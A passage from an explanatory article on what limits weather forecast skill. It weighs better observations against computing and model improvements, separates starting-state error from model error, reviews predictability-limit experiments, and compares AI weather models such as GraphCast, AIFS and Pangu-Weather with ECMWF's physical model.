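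Near the surface and in the lower atmosphere, its estimates were more accurate than those of both HRES and ERA5, ECMWF's widely used reanalysis. Its forecasts beat HRES on 91% of the measures tested. It used no aircraft observations and only 38 of the 8,461 channels on one of its main infrared instruments.

FuXiWeather2 therefore probably extracts more information from some observations than conventional assimilation does, at least near the ground, where physical models have known errors. But it was trained to match station readings as well as ERA5, so some of its advantage may come from fitting the stations' peculiarities. Part of its skill also comes from conventional assimilation, which produced ERA5. A direct test would give a neural system and a conventional one the same observations and compare their results with readings from instruments that neither had used.

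## Have weather forecasts improved through better observations or through more computing?

Better observations and more computing have both improved weather forecasts, but since about 2000 most of the gain has come from better models and better data assimilation, with less from additional observations. Faster computers made much of this possible, although scientists also had to develop the methods.

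### A day per decade

Meteorologists usually measure progress by how well forecasts predict the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 km up, because this height shows large weather patterns clearly. They subtract the normal height for the place and season from both the forecast height and the height later estimated from observations, then calculate how closely the two sets of differences match. A perfect forecast scores 100%. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, count forecasts above 60% as useful and those above 80% as highly accurate.

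By this measure, forecasts for three to ten days ahead have gained about one day per decade since the early 1980s. A six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. *Diagnostics at ECMWF* (Rodwell and Jung, 2009) reports that ECMWF also aimed to extend the range at which the score falls to 60% by one day per decade.

Computing power grew about tenfold every five years over the same period, so each extra day came with roughly a hundredfold increase. The observations and the science were improving too, so this doesn't show that a hundredfold increase in computing power alone adds a day. In 2015, weather centres used about ten million observations a day on computers that ran at around a petaflop (10^15 operations per second). By 2025, ECMWF was using 60 million a day and had 30 petaflops, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

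*Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) found that the average error of six-day forecasts had reached its lowest level on record in both hemispheres. This happened in the Northern Hemisphere even though the weather had become more changeable. In the Southern Hemisphere, slightly less changeable weather probably helped. The share of ensemble forecasts with large errors in temperature near the ground has fallen from about 7% to 3% over 20 years. But the lead time at which the 500-hectopascal score drops to 80% showed no clear improvement in the latest year.

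ECMWF's November 2024 upgrade to its physical model improved its ensemble forecasts of the upper air more than any other single upgrade since 2011, Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025*. AI weather models have since moved about a third of a day ahead of the physical model.

### Running an old system on new observations

Researchers can isolate the effect of observations by running a fixed forecasting system over many years of changing observations, as reanalyses do. ERA-Interim, the predecessor of ERA5, used ECMWF's 2006 model and assimilation method, on an 80 km grid, for every year from 1979 to 2019. ECMWF also ran forecasts with the same model, starting from the reanalysis. If these forecasts improve over the years, the cause must be either better observations or more predictable weather.

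Thorpe (2013), in *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts*, compared the fixed system with the operational one, which ECMWF kept upgrading. Between 2001 and early 2013, the operational system's score for six-day forecasts rose by about 7.5 percentage points per decade. The fixed system's score rose by about 1.5 points per decade, most likely because of better observations. On these figures, better observations account for about a fifth of the improvement, and changes to the model and the assimilation account for the rest.

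The comparison also explained an apparent halt in progress. From the end of 2009, the operational score stopped rising for more than three years, although ECMWF's tests showed that each new version of the system was better than the last. The score depends on the weather as well as on the forecast:

score ≈ 1 − E²/(2A²)

Here E is the typical forecast error and A is how far the real weather typically departs from normal. With Thorpe's figures of 53 metres for E and 94 metres for A, the formula gives 84%. The fixed system's error was 62 metres, which gives 78%. Increasing A raises the score even if E stays the same.

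The winters of 2009–10 and 2010–11 had unusually large and persistent departures from normal, with high pressure over the Arctic, and the scores of both systems jumped. When the weather returned to normal, the fixed system's score fell, while upgrades kept the operational score roughly level. The operational system's error in metres continued to fall for most of the period.

Such swings are large compared with a year's progress, so forecasters now routinely compare their scores with those of a fixed system. Haiden, Janousek and Hersbach tested this method in *ERA5 aids in forecast performance monitoring*, using five-day temperature forecasts outside the tropics. Forecasts from two fixed systems, ERA-Interim and ERA5, reproduced 80% and 88% of the day-to-day variation in the operational forecast's error. Most of the variation therefore came from the weather being easier or harder to predict.

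A fifth probably underestimates the contribution of observations. According to *Operational global reanalysis* (Hersbach, de Rosnay and colleagues, 2018), ERA-Interim could not take full advantage of instruments introduced after 2006, and the number of observations it could use was falling by 2018. Its old assimilation method may also have extracted less from the new observations than a modern one would. The 1.5 points measure the gain from better observations in a system that nobody has adapted to use them.

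ERA5 uses ECMWF's 2016 system on a 31 km grid throughout. *The ERA5 global reanalysis* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020) reports that ERA5 used about 30 times as many observations for 2017 as for 1980. The estimated uncertainty of its starting states shrank almost everywhere over that period, and its forecasts improved. But averaging 30 times as many readings reduces random error by a factor of only 5.5 at best, and many satellite readings overlap or share the same errors.

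### Running a new system on old observations

The opposite test applies a newer system to the same past weather. For the same dates, ERA5 forecasts match the accuracy of ERA-Interim forecasts up to one day further ahead. The two systems are ten years apart, so a decade of work on models and assimilation gained up to a day with largely the same observations. That is close to the overall long-run rate of improvement in forecasts. Some of the gain still came from observations, because ERA5 used additional instruments and many reprocessed records.

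Hersbach and colleagues think the gain at short range came mainly from better starting states, and that the better model contributed more at longer range. ECMWF regularly reruns forecasts for past years to calibrate its current ones. These reruns improved when ECMWF switched their starting states from ERA-Interim to ERA5 in June 2019, which supports the claim about short range. Early tests had found gains up to four weeks ahead, even when the researchers used ERA-Interim as the record of the actual weather.

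In that comparison, the instruments had taken most of their readings years or decades earlier. Better computation produced a more accurate estimate of the same past state, which led to better forecasts. Errors in the starting state can therefore limit a forecast even when the instruments do not.

### Model, assimilation or observations?

Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, tried to divide about 30 years of progress among the model, the assimilation and the observations. They used ERA-Interim forecasts to estimate the effect of observations, and a simple equation for error growth to help separate the other two. The equation goes back to work by Lorenz in 1982, which Amnon Dalcher and Eugenia Kalnay extended in 1987. A common form is

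dE/dt = (αE + S)(1 − E/E_max)

The term αE is the chaotic growth of existing errors. S is the error that a faulty model adds even when the starting state is perfect. The last factor slows the growth as the error approaches its maximum, E_max. Better observations or assimilation reduce the initial E, while a better model reduces S.

A study that used ERA-Interim, a reconstruction of past weather, found that model improvements had reduced forecast errors the most. Better estimates of the atmosphere's starting state made a large contribution around the year 2000, and changes in the available observations contributed less. The result applies to the middle of the lower atmosphere outside the tropics. It also leaves out the arrival of weather satellites, which were already in use in 1979, when ERA-Interim begins. A comparison starting in the 1950s might give observations a much larger share.

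The "model improvements" that Källén and Magnusson describe come only partly from computing power. They include both finer grids, which need faster computers, and better descriptions of physical processes, which need research. In a current experiment, ECMWF runs a version of its model with a 4.4 km grid alongside the standard 9 km version, which gives some idea of what a finer grid adds without other major changes. The finer grid needs about eight times as much computing, even with the same number of vertical layers. Haiden and colleagues report that the finer version's errors in temperature and wind near the ground are a few percent smaller in forecasts up to five days ahead.

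The November 2024 upgrade improved near-surface forecasts more, without a finer forecast grid. In the northern winter, it improved the ensemble's temperature score by 11% one day ahead and by 2% ten days ahead. Part of the improvement came from adding day and night temperature readings from ordinary weather stations to the main atmospheric assimilation, which had previously taken only daytime humidity readings from those stations. ECMWF also halved the grid spacing of the ensemble it uses to estimate uncertainty in the starting state, and improved its description of cities, vegetation and soil.

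Assigning the whole gain from those thermometer readings to measurement, computing or science would be arbitrary. Bauer and colleagues explain why this problem is general. A more accurate model produces short forecasts that agree better with the observations, which makes the observations easier to assimilate. The centre can then use more of them, and the forecasts improve again. If two changes each help only when the other is present, there is no unique way to divide the gain between them.

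The Southern Hemisphere is the clearest example. It is mostly ocean and has few weather stations, and in the 1980s its forecasts were far worse than those for the Northern Hemisphere. After 1999 the two became almost equally accurate. Satellites supplied the missing observations, but they had been in orbit for decades. Bauer and colleagues attribute the improvement to variational assimilation, which let forecasters use the satellites' radiation measurements effectively. ECMWF introduced 4D-Var, a form of this method, in 1997 after more than ten years of development. Without the satellites, the method would have had few observations to use over the southern oceans.

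Weather centres still collect far more observations than they use. In 2025 ECMWF received about 800 million a day, and its physical model used 60 million, or 7.5%. The selected data contain most of the information that matters for a given forecast, but some important measurements are scarce. In 2015, Bauer and colleagues identified wind high above the tropics as a serious gap.

### Taking observations away

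Researchers can measure what an instrument contributes by leaving out its data and repeating the forecast. McNally, Bonavita and Thépaut did this in *The role of satellite data in the forecasting of Hurricane Sandy* (2014). In October 2012, Sandy turned sharply west and struck New Jersey, an unusual path that ECMWF had predicted eight days ahead.

Removing the geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, changed the predicted timing slightly, but the forecast still brought Sandy ashore in roughly the right place. Without the polar-orbiting satellites, which supplied about 90% of the observations, the forecast four to five days ahead kept Sandy well out to sea and brought it to Maine a day late. The researchers recovered some of the lost accuracy by recalculating the uncertainties for the smaller set of observations, so that the assimilation made more use of the geostationary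 data.

The experiment covers only one storm, which ECMWF had forecast exceptionally well. Withholding experiments also have a general weakness because instruments overlap. Removing one type may do little harm because another measures nearly the same thing, but removing both may do great harm. The losses from separate experiments therefore do not add up to the total value of the observing network.

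Bauer and colleagues describe an experiment that supplied information a forecast had lacked. A six-day forecast for 15 February 2014 had large errors over Europe. They traced these errors back along the path of an atmospheric wave to the tropical eastern Pacific, where wind observations were sparse and the forecast had gone badly wrong within 24 hours. They then reran the forecast while steering that region towards the state later estimated from observations, which reduced the error over Europe by about half.

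Better wind measurements in the Pacific might have helped less, because the researchers corrected the region throughout the forecast. This removed both errors in the starting state and errors the model introduced there later. Even so, the experiment shows that a gap in observations on one side of the world can spoil a forecast on the other side within a week.

The United States reduced its weather-balloon launches in 2025, when the National Weather Service was short of staff. A proper test of the damage would run the same forecasts with and without the missing balloons. Comparing forecast scores before and after the cuts would be misleading, as it was for ECMWF's scores after 2009, because the weather may have become easier or harder to predict and the models have changed.

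### How many more days could better starting states add?

Past progress gives little indication of how much further forecasts can improve. To estimate that, researchers run a model twice from slightly different starting states and treat one run as the real weather and the other as the forecast. The same equations produce both runs, so the forecast has no model error. The researchers can then shrink the starting difference as much as they like and measure how much longer the two runs stay similar.

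*What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) puts the practical limit for forecasting day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes at about ten days, based on ECMWF's 9 km model and an American model with a 3 km grid. Reducing the uncertainty in today's starting conditions tenfold extended this limit by up to five days, but by much less for small features such as thunderstorms.

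Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather*, looked for the point at which reducing uncertainty in the starting state stops improving forecasts. They ran ICON, a German weather model, on a 40 km grid for 12 real weather situations, reducing the uncertainty in steps to a thousandth of its current level. Perfecting the starting state extended predictability by four to five days in total, and nearly all of this gain came from the first 90% reduction.

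This result conflicts with the simple horizon formula, in which every tenfold reduction in uncertainty adds the same amount of time. If the first reduction adds four to five days, the next two should have added another eight to ten, but they added almost nothing because errors then grew differently. At today's level of uncertainty, errors are already present in the large weather patterns and grow there. Below about a tenth of that level, new errors grow very quickly in rain clouds, where condensing water releases heat, and then spread to larger scales. This multi-scale butterfly effect made little difference on average at today's level of uncertainty.

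In *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations* (2018), Falko Judt compared two model runs that started almost identical. The global model had a 4 km grid, fine enough to represent large thunderstorms directly. For the first two days, the differences between the runs grew mainly through thunderstorms and other small weather systems. From then until about day 13, they grew with the large storms of the middle latitudes. Judt estimated that weather in the lower atmosphere as a whole can be predicted at most two to three weeks ahead. A second study, *Atmospheric Predictability of the Tropics, Middle Latitudes, and Polar Regions* (2020), found that the limit was longer in the tropics.

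| Study | Grid | Starting difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, ECMWF model | 9 km | A tenth of current uncertainty | Up to 5 days gained |
| Selz and colleagues | 40 km | From current uncertainty down to 0.1% of it | 4 to 5 days gained, nearly all by the time 10% remained |
| Judt (2018) | 4 km | Almost none | Limit of 2 to 3 weeks |
| Judt (2020) | About 4 km | Almost none | Just over 2 weeks in middle and polar latitudes, more than 20 days in the tropics |

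These limits apply to the weather on a particular day, averaged over large regions. According to Bauer and colleagues, small-scale events can be predicted only hours to days ahead, but changes in the largest weather patterns can be predicted about a month ahead and some worldwide anomalies about a season ahead.

A tenfold reduction in uncertainty would be hard to achieve with more instruments alone. If random errors fell only through averaging, a tenfold reduction would require a hundred times as many independent observations, or six billion a day at ECMWF instead of 60 million. Better assimilation and placing new instruments where errors grow fastest would both lower that number. At the historical rate of a day per decade, gaining four to five days would take 40 to 50 years, but much of that progress came from improving the model, which these experiments assume is perfect.

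That assumption also affects the limits. The two runs drift apart at the model's rate, so if small-scale errors grow too slowly in the model, the atmosphere will look more predictable than it is. A 40 km grid cannot represent individual thunderstorms, so Selz and colleagues approximated their effects and added random variation. When they left out the variation, forecasts from nearly perfect starting states lasted 5% to 10% longer. Judt's finer grid reduces this problem but still leaves out small clouds and most turbulence.

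## Does forecast error come from the starting state or from the model?

Forecast error comes from both the starting state and the model, and researchers cannot yet tell exactly how much comes from each. Model error is therefore a third possible limit on forecasts, besides measurement and computing power.

Errors in the starting state and errors in the model are hard to separate because they soon look alike. Suppose a faulty model puts a storm 50 km too far east after six hours. Chaos then amplifies that error just as it would a 50 km error in the observations. By day five, the forecaster can see that the storm is in the wrong place but not which kind of error put it there.

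### A pendulum on film

A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, is simple enough to show how the two sources of error might be separated. Researchers at IBM filmed a real one with a high-speed camera and published the positions of three markers on it. In *Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling*, the blogger chaotropy used 16 of the 21 recorded runs to fit eight coefficients in the standard equations of motion, then tested the equations on the other five. The analysis is one blogger's work, but the method is sound.

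Starting from a measured state, the equations followed the real pendulum for a median of 0.91 seconds. To find out how much of the error came from the camera's measurements, chaotropy ran the equations again from a second state, shifted by about the camera's tracking error, so the film cannot show which state is right. The two runs stayed within a tenth of the pendulum's length of each other for 1.40 seconds. Both used the same equations, so they diverged only because their starting states differed.

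The real pendulum diverged from the forecast 0.49 seconds earlier than that. The equations assume rigid rods, frictionless joints and motion in a flat plane, and the real device has none of these. A small neural network trained on the same 16 runs did worse than the equations, with forecasts that lasted only 0.50 seconds, although a larger one might have done better.

By chaotropy's estimate, a camera ten times sharper would raise the 1.40-second ceiling to about 2.5 seconds, but the actual forecast would gain much less. Errors in this pendulum grow tenfold in about 1.1 seconds, so falling 0.49 seconds short of the ceiling is equivalent to starting with an error almost three times as large. Most of the error at 0.91 seconds therefore comes from the equations. By this rough calculation, a perfect camera would extend the forecast by at most about 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.49 for perfect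 equations.

These figures depend on the camera's errors being random from frame to frame. If the errors persist across frames, the method exaggerates the effect of the wrong equations. It is also disputed whether the camera ran at 400 or 500 frames per second. The higher speed would shorten all the times by a fifth, but the equations would still fall short of the ceiling by the same proportion.

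### How long can a wrong model stay close to the truth?

In *Model error in weather forecasting*, Orrell, Smith and colleagues (2001) asked whether any starting state close to the observed one would keep a weather model near the real weather. If such a state exists, a better starting state could have prevented the forecast error; otherwise, the model is at fault.

They first tried this on Lorenz's three-variable model. In the "true" system, one of the constants was 28, and in the forecaster's model it was 28.1. They placed 500 starting points at random within 0.01 of the true state. Some of the resulting runs were still within 0.01 of the truth after 0.04 time units, but none were after 0.08. Chaos increases an average error by only about 8% in 0.08 time units, so it was the wrong constant that had pushed the whole ensemble off course.

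To measure this push in a larger model, they start the model from the true state, run it for a few hours, and record how far and in which direction it misses. They then return to the truth, run the next few hours, and so on. Adding up the misses, with their directions, gives a quantity they call the drift. Because each short run begins again from the truth, earlier errors have no chance to grow. For a run that stays close to the truth, the total error after time t is roughly

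e(t) = M(t) e(0) + d(t)

Here e(0) is the starting-state error, M(t) describes how the model stretches or shrinks it, and d(t) is the drift.

A forecaster who knew the drift in advance could choose a starting state that partly cancels it. If errors neither grew nor shrank, the best starting state would be half the drift away from the truth, on the side opposite the drift, so that the forecast ended half the drift away on the other side. The initial offset can cancel more of the drift in directions where errors grow, and cancels less where they shrink. Orrell and colleagues showed that it cancels no more than half the drift on average, as long as the drift isn't biased toward directions where errors grow. So a model usually cannot stay closer to the truth than half its drift, wherever it starts.

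They then applied this rule to ECMWF's forecasting model, using a combined measure of wind and temperature errors north of 30°N. By that measure, the typical uncertainty in a starting state was about 45 units, and the model's average drift in six hours was 138 units. Half of that drift, 69 units, is more than the uncertainty, so no starting state could be expected to keep the model within 45 units of the truth for even six hours. They estimated that the model could stay that close for about four hours.

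The way the errors grew also suggested a faulty model. Chaotic growth should make errors grow faster and faster, but for about three days they grew roughly as the square root of time. Drift can explain this because its direction changed almost at random from one day to the next. Random steps partly cancel, so four of them carry a forecast only about twice as far as one. Orrell and colleagues concluded that model error was the main source of forecast error for the first 72 hours. They estimated that the chaotic growth of earlier errors became about as large as model error after five days.

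A weakness of this argument is that it treats ECMWF's own estimate of the weather as the truth. If an error in that estimate spoiled the next six-hour forecast, the method counted the resulting forecast error as model error, even though it came from the starting state. The paper acknowledges that the distinction is "somewhat artificial" and that errors in the estimate could also bend the growth curve, even with a perfect model. The curve came from only five starting dates. For the height of the 500-hectopascal surface, the standard measure, the square-root growth usually lasted only a day or so.

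In another test, they used a run of a finer version of the model in place of the real weather, so they knew the true state. They then searched for starting states from which two coarser versions would stay close to that run. After two days, the best runs they found missed by 82 and 114 units. These errors seem to come from the models' coarseness, although a better search might have found closer runs.

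The four-hour figure is the time for which a model can match all the winds and temperatures as closely as forecasters knew them at the start. This is also a much stricter test than the forecast horizon, and a forecast that fails it after four hours may still be useful for a week. The figure doesn't describe today's models, which have had 25 more years of improvement. Källén and Magnusson found that better models reduced ECMWF's errors more than better starting states did, which is at least consistent with a large model error in 2001.

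### Do very small flaws matter?

ECMWF's model had large flaws by this measure. Frigg and colleagues, whose fish-population example appeared earlier, make the stronger claim that even the slightest flaw in a nonlinear model can ruin its probability forecasts. They call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, and it contradicts forecasters' usual assumption that a nearly correct model gives nearly correct predictions. They consider it the more serious of the two effects because forecasters can allow for an uncertain starting state by running an ensemble but have no equally good remedy for wrong equations.

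Ordinary chaos explains why the predictions in the fish example had failed by week eight. Forecast errors double each week on average, so the largest one-week error from the forecaster's rule, 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, grows to 0.64 in seven weeks. The flaw in the rule acts like a small error in the starting state that the forecaster makes again every week.

The example also depends on good measurements, because a tiny model error does the most harm when the starting-state error is even smaller. If the forecaster had known the fish population only to within 0.05, the ensemble would have spread over most of the scale in four or five weeks under either rule, and the two sets of predictions would have overlapped.

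Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg replied in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017). They accept that model error sometimes destroys a forecast faster than ordinary chaos does, but they question how common this is. In their view, small flaws in a model need not grow chaotically, and the fish example is not typical.

The forecaster's rule in that example, 4x(1−x), is fragile. Replacing the 4 with certain numbers arbitrarily close to it turns the chaos into a repeating cycle. Mathematicians call a system structurally unstable if changes to its rules, however small, can produce a different kind of behaviour. Frigg and Smith (2022) claim in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* that if a model is structurally unstable, errors in its structure limit its probability forecasts in principle. They reject the criticisms that Winsberg and various co-authors had by then made in at least four publications.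 Some of the disagreement may come from the name, since *Climate modelling and structural stability* observes that people use "hawkmoth effect" rather loosely.

The condition is hard to check for a model with hundreds of millions of variables. Whether it holds may not matter much in practice for weather, because forecasters can compare their probabilities with what happens every day and correct them. Nobody can yet check climate projections for 2080 this way, so the philosophers' dispute matters most for climate models.

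### Thirty days with hindsight

AI weather models have made it much easier to find a starting state that keeps a forecast accurate. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, forecasts the world's weather in six-hour steps. Because it is a neural network, a computer can work backward through it to calculate how changing any number in the starting state would alter the error many days later.

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used this to adjust GraphCast's starting states. They ran a forecast from a state in the ERA5 reanalysis, compared it with ERA5's record of the following days, and changed the starting state slightly to reduce the error. They repeated these steps hundreds of times. Like Swanson and colleagues in 1998, they began with a short window, here two days, and lengthened it in stages.

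They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. The squared error of the ten-day forecasts fell by 86% on average, with a range of 77% to 91%, so the typical error fell by about 63%. For 61 of the dates, they fitted 32 days of weather instead of 14. These forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height stayed above the usual 60% threshold for 27.5 days and still had detectable skill on day 33.

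Vonich and Hakim saw this result as a challenge to the two-week limit. They argued that if small-scale errors must ruin any forecast within about two weeks, no starting state should lead to a good month-long forecast. They suggested that small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns only weakly. GraphCast's grid spacing was one degree, about 110 km at the equator, so the result doesn't show how well thunderstorms or other small features can be forecast.

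No one could have made these forecasts in advance, because the search for better starting states used the weather that the forecasts were supposed to predict. Such later data let researchers estimate a past state far more accurately than a present one. Forecasters also cannot reuse old adjustments, because the changes to temperature and wind had little in common with those made a few days earlier, and adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by only 1% to 2%.

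It is less clear whether the experiment shows how predictable the atmosphere is. Suppose someone tosses a coin 30 times and uses the results as the binary digits of a starting number between 0 and 1, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A model then repeatedly doubles the number and drops anything before the binary point, predicting heads whenever the number is at least one half. It predicts all 30 tosses correctly, but only because the starting number was made from their results. The coin is still as unpredictable as before.

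GraphCast has much less freedom than this. In the 32-day experiment, the starting state contained only 1.6% as many numbers as the forecast had to match. Searching ten times longer barely reduced the error further. The adjustments to the starting state were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the weather. On average, they strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Separate evidence suggests that this circulation is too weak in ERA5, so some of the adjustment is probably a real correction.

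But the 27.5 days of useful skill all fall within the 32 days that Vonich and Hakim fitted. The forecasts fitted to only 14 days stayed better than the unadjusted ones until about day 30, but this is no stronger as evidence. The fitting had already brought them close to the real weather on day 14, and a new forecast started from accurate data on that day would also have stayed close for a while.

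### A second model as referee

If the adjustments corrected the starting state, they should help other models too. Vonich and Hakim therefore ran Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model from Huawei with a different design, from the 732 adjusted states. Its error fell by at most 21%, on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. Some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse. In an earlier study of one heatwave, the two models had improved about equally at ten days, and Vonich and Hakim had concluded that model error was not critical. The larger sample suggests that model error matters more than they had concluded.

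Part of the gap has technical causes. GraphCast starts from two states six hours apart, and Pangu-Weather could use only one of them. Pangu-Weather also leaves out vertical wind and has a finer grid, so the states needed an extra conversion. The rest of the gap suggests that many of the adjustments cancelled GraphCast's own errors.

In a second paper, from November 2026, Vonich and Hakim kept the starting state fixed and changed the model. They adjusted GraphCast's weights, the numbers it learned in training, separately for each of 36 forecasts from 2017. This reduced the average error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting states of the same forecasts. Adjusting both reduced it by 80%. The weight changes involved about 180,000 adjustable numbers, half a percent of the model's total, while a starting state has 10.8 million.

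So either correction could account for nearly all of the improvement, and we can't tell from the improvement alone which one is right. Vonich and Hakim confirmed this by adjusting the weights and the starting state together and gradually shifting the balance between them. The error in the 500-hectopascal height fell by 74% to 80%, whether the search relied almost entirely on the weights or almost entirely on the starting state.

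The search then used Pangu-Weather to check changes to the starting state. It could keep a change only if the change improved both GraphCast's and Pangu-Weather's forecasts. If the change improved only GraphCast's forecast, the search discarded it and changed GraphCast's weights instead.

| Reduction in ten-day error | Without the referee | With the referee |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, adjusted starting state only | 79% | 31% |
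| Pangu-Weather, same starting state | 14% | 21% |
| GraphCast, adjusted starting state and weights | – | 75% |

The gap between the two models narrowed from 64 percentage points (before rounding) to 10. GraphCast still gained almost as much overall, but most of that gain now depended on the changed weights. If the changes to the starting state that helped both models are the real corrections, most of the original 79% gain came from making up for GraphCast's flaws.

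The narrower gap is partly a product of the method, since the search rejected any starting-state change that didn't help Pangu-Weather. ERA5 also supplied both the starting states and the record used to score the two models, so the check against Pangu-Weather could have missed errors in ERA5 or flaws that the models share. Forecasts from a third model, or readings from instruments that ERA5 did not use, would be a better test. With the original starting states, GraphCast's new weights improved the forecast by 7% on the first day but made it 9% worse on the fifth, so they did not make the model better overall.

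In a last experiment, Vonich and Hakim fitted separate changes to the weights for each day of the forecast, and the error fell by 87%. Some of that improvement may be overfitting, because the added freedom lets the model match details of one particular record that would not hold for another. Vonich and Hakim could not separate overfitting from real correction in this experiment or the earlier ones, so they now doubt their reading of the 30-day result as evidence that the atmosphere is predictable for longer than people thought. The result still shows that GraphCast can follow a month of past weather from a suitably chosen starting state.

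Weather centres can also separate the two errors by running one centre's model from another centre's starting state. According to Vonich and Hakim's review of such experiments, errors that vary from case to case usually come from the starting state, while errors that recur in every forecast come from the model. This separation is incomplete because a centre uses its model to estimate the starting state. Where observations are sparse, the model's recurring errors remain in the estimate and pass into the next forecast. Better equations or more observations would reduce the starting-state error there.

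## What do AI weather models show about the limit?

AI weather models show that some of the old limit on forecasts came from errors in the physical models. Starting from the same estimate of the atmosphere, AI models can predict up to a day further ahead than physical models, with far less computing. They are a poor guide to the intrinsic limit, because most of them don't reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors that meteorologists think causes it.

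### How an AI weather model works

An AI weather model is a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere at one time and estimates the state a few hours later:

x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t))

Here x is the list of temperatures, winds and other quantities at every grid point, NN is the network, and Δt is the time step, often 6 to 24 hours. For a ten-day forecast in six-hour steps, the computer applies the network 40 times and uses each output as the next input.

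Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match past weather. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes how ECMWF trains its model, AIFS, in two stages. The first stage trains the network to predict six hours ahead, using the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2022. The second extends this to forecasts of up to 72 hours, in which the network works from its own earlier outputs. This stage uses the starting states that ECMWF estimates for its daily forecasts.

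Most of these networks contain no equations of motion, and they take very long steps. On a 20 km grid, the physical model ICON takes 2,400 steps of 36 seconds to cover a day, which Pangu-Weather can cover in one step. Selz and Craig (2023) ran three-day experiments with both models, and each experiment took 16 core-hours (hours on one processor core) with Pangu-Weather and 2,900 with ICON. With a 2.5 km grid, ICON took 1.3 million core-hours.

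The American weather agency NOAA has run an AI model, AIGFS, since December 2025. According to *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* (Lee, 2026), AIGFS finishes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes with 0.3% of the computing that NOAA's physical model uses. Such comparisons leave out the computing used for training, for the reanalysis that supplied the training data, and for the data assimilation that produces each starting state.

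### Up to a day gained

ECMWF began running AIFS alongside its physical model in February 2025 and added an ensemble version in July. Haiden and Chevallier report that AIFS typically reduces errors by 5% to 15% in forecasts several days ahead. The improvement in rain forecasts is equivalent to half a day to a day of extra lead time.

*Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) reports that the physical model's error in five-day forecasts of temperature at a height of about 1.5 km had fallen by 40% since 1985. The AI model, AIFS, reduced the error by another 10%, an improvement that would have taken the physical model about eight years at its average rate since 1985.

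Google's models have made similar gains. Lee reports that GraphCast beat HRES, ECMWF's main physical forecast, on more than 90% of 1,380 measures. GenCast, a later Google ensemble model, beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 measures and produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes. Its successor, WeatherNext 2, makes each forecast in under a minute on one chip, according to Google's *WeatherNext 2*.

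For tropical cyclones, Google DeepMind (2026) found that three-day forecasts from its WeatherNext model were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. A University at Albany team independently tested Google's cyclone model on 385 storms between June 2022 and May 2026. The model beat NOAA's official hurricane models at every lead time from one to five days, according to 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026). It also tended to underestimate the storms' peak strength, and its ranges of possible outcomes were too narrow.

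AI models also do worse in some other situations. AIFS predicts the tracks of cyclones better than the physical model but usually predicts their strength less well, and its near-surface temperature forecasts are worse in mountainous areas. Lee cites a May 2026 study in which HRES consistently forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi.

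### What the gain says about the old limit

AIFS and ECMWF's physical model start from the same estimate of the atmosphere, so better observations cannot explain why AIFS is more accurate. AIFS also uses less computing during the forecast, so more computing there cannot explain it either. The most likely explanation is that AIFS has less model error. If so, flaws in the physical model had shortened useful forecasts by as much time as AIFS has added, and possibly by more, because AIFS has flaws too.

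Part of the gain may come from the way forecasters measure errors. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city. A forecast that picks one path will be badly wrong half the time. Averaging the two paths gives a blurred forecast that is never completely right but has a smaller squared error on average. Training a network to minimise average error therefore rewards blurring. Haiden found that successive AIFS forecasts for the same day changed about 20% less than the physical model's. Up to five days ahead, they were about as steady as the average of a physical ensemble.

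Ensembles offer a fairer comparison because the standard score for probability forecasts does not reward blurring. By that score, the AIFS ensemble still reduced temperature errors by up to 10% at an altitude of 1.5 km and up to 15% near the ground, so most of the improvement seems to be real.

Computing still matters, but forecasters now do much of it before the forecast starts. When ECMWF upgraded its physical model in 2026, the starting states changed, and ECMWF retrained AIFS on data from the new version. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that the retrained model did better than the old one when both started from the new states. Google's WeatherNext 3, released in September 2026, also takes in raw satellite data, so improvements in its forecasts might come from better starting states as well as better rules.

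A gain of up to a day is small compared with the four to five days that a nearly perfect starting state might add, according to an estimate from physical models. AI models produce a different estimate.

### A thousandth of today's error

Selz and Craig tested Pangu-Weather and ICON on weather from 26 June 2021, when there were many thunderstorms over North America. They ran each model several times from slightly different starting states. The differences matched the uncertainty in ECMWF's estimate of the atmosphere in one set of runs and were a thousand times smaller in another. They then measured how far the winds about 9 km up diverged over three days.

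When the runs started with differences of the usual size, the two models behaved similarly after the first day. When the starting differences were tiny, ICON's runs diverged extremely fast at first and then slowed to the ordinary rate after about two days. Pangu-Weather's runs diverged at almost the same slow rate as they had with the larger differences. After three days, the differences had about 100,000 times less energy in Pangu-Weather than in ICON, so the differences in wind speed were about 300 times smaller.

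The size of the starting differences also had less effect on where the runs disagreed in Pangu-Weather than in ICON. In Pangu-Weather, the maps of disagreement for large and tiny starting differences had a correlation of 0.74. In ICON the correlation was only 0.21, because tiny errors grow mainly in rain clouds.

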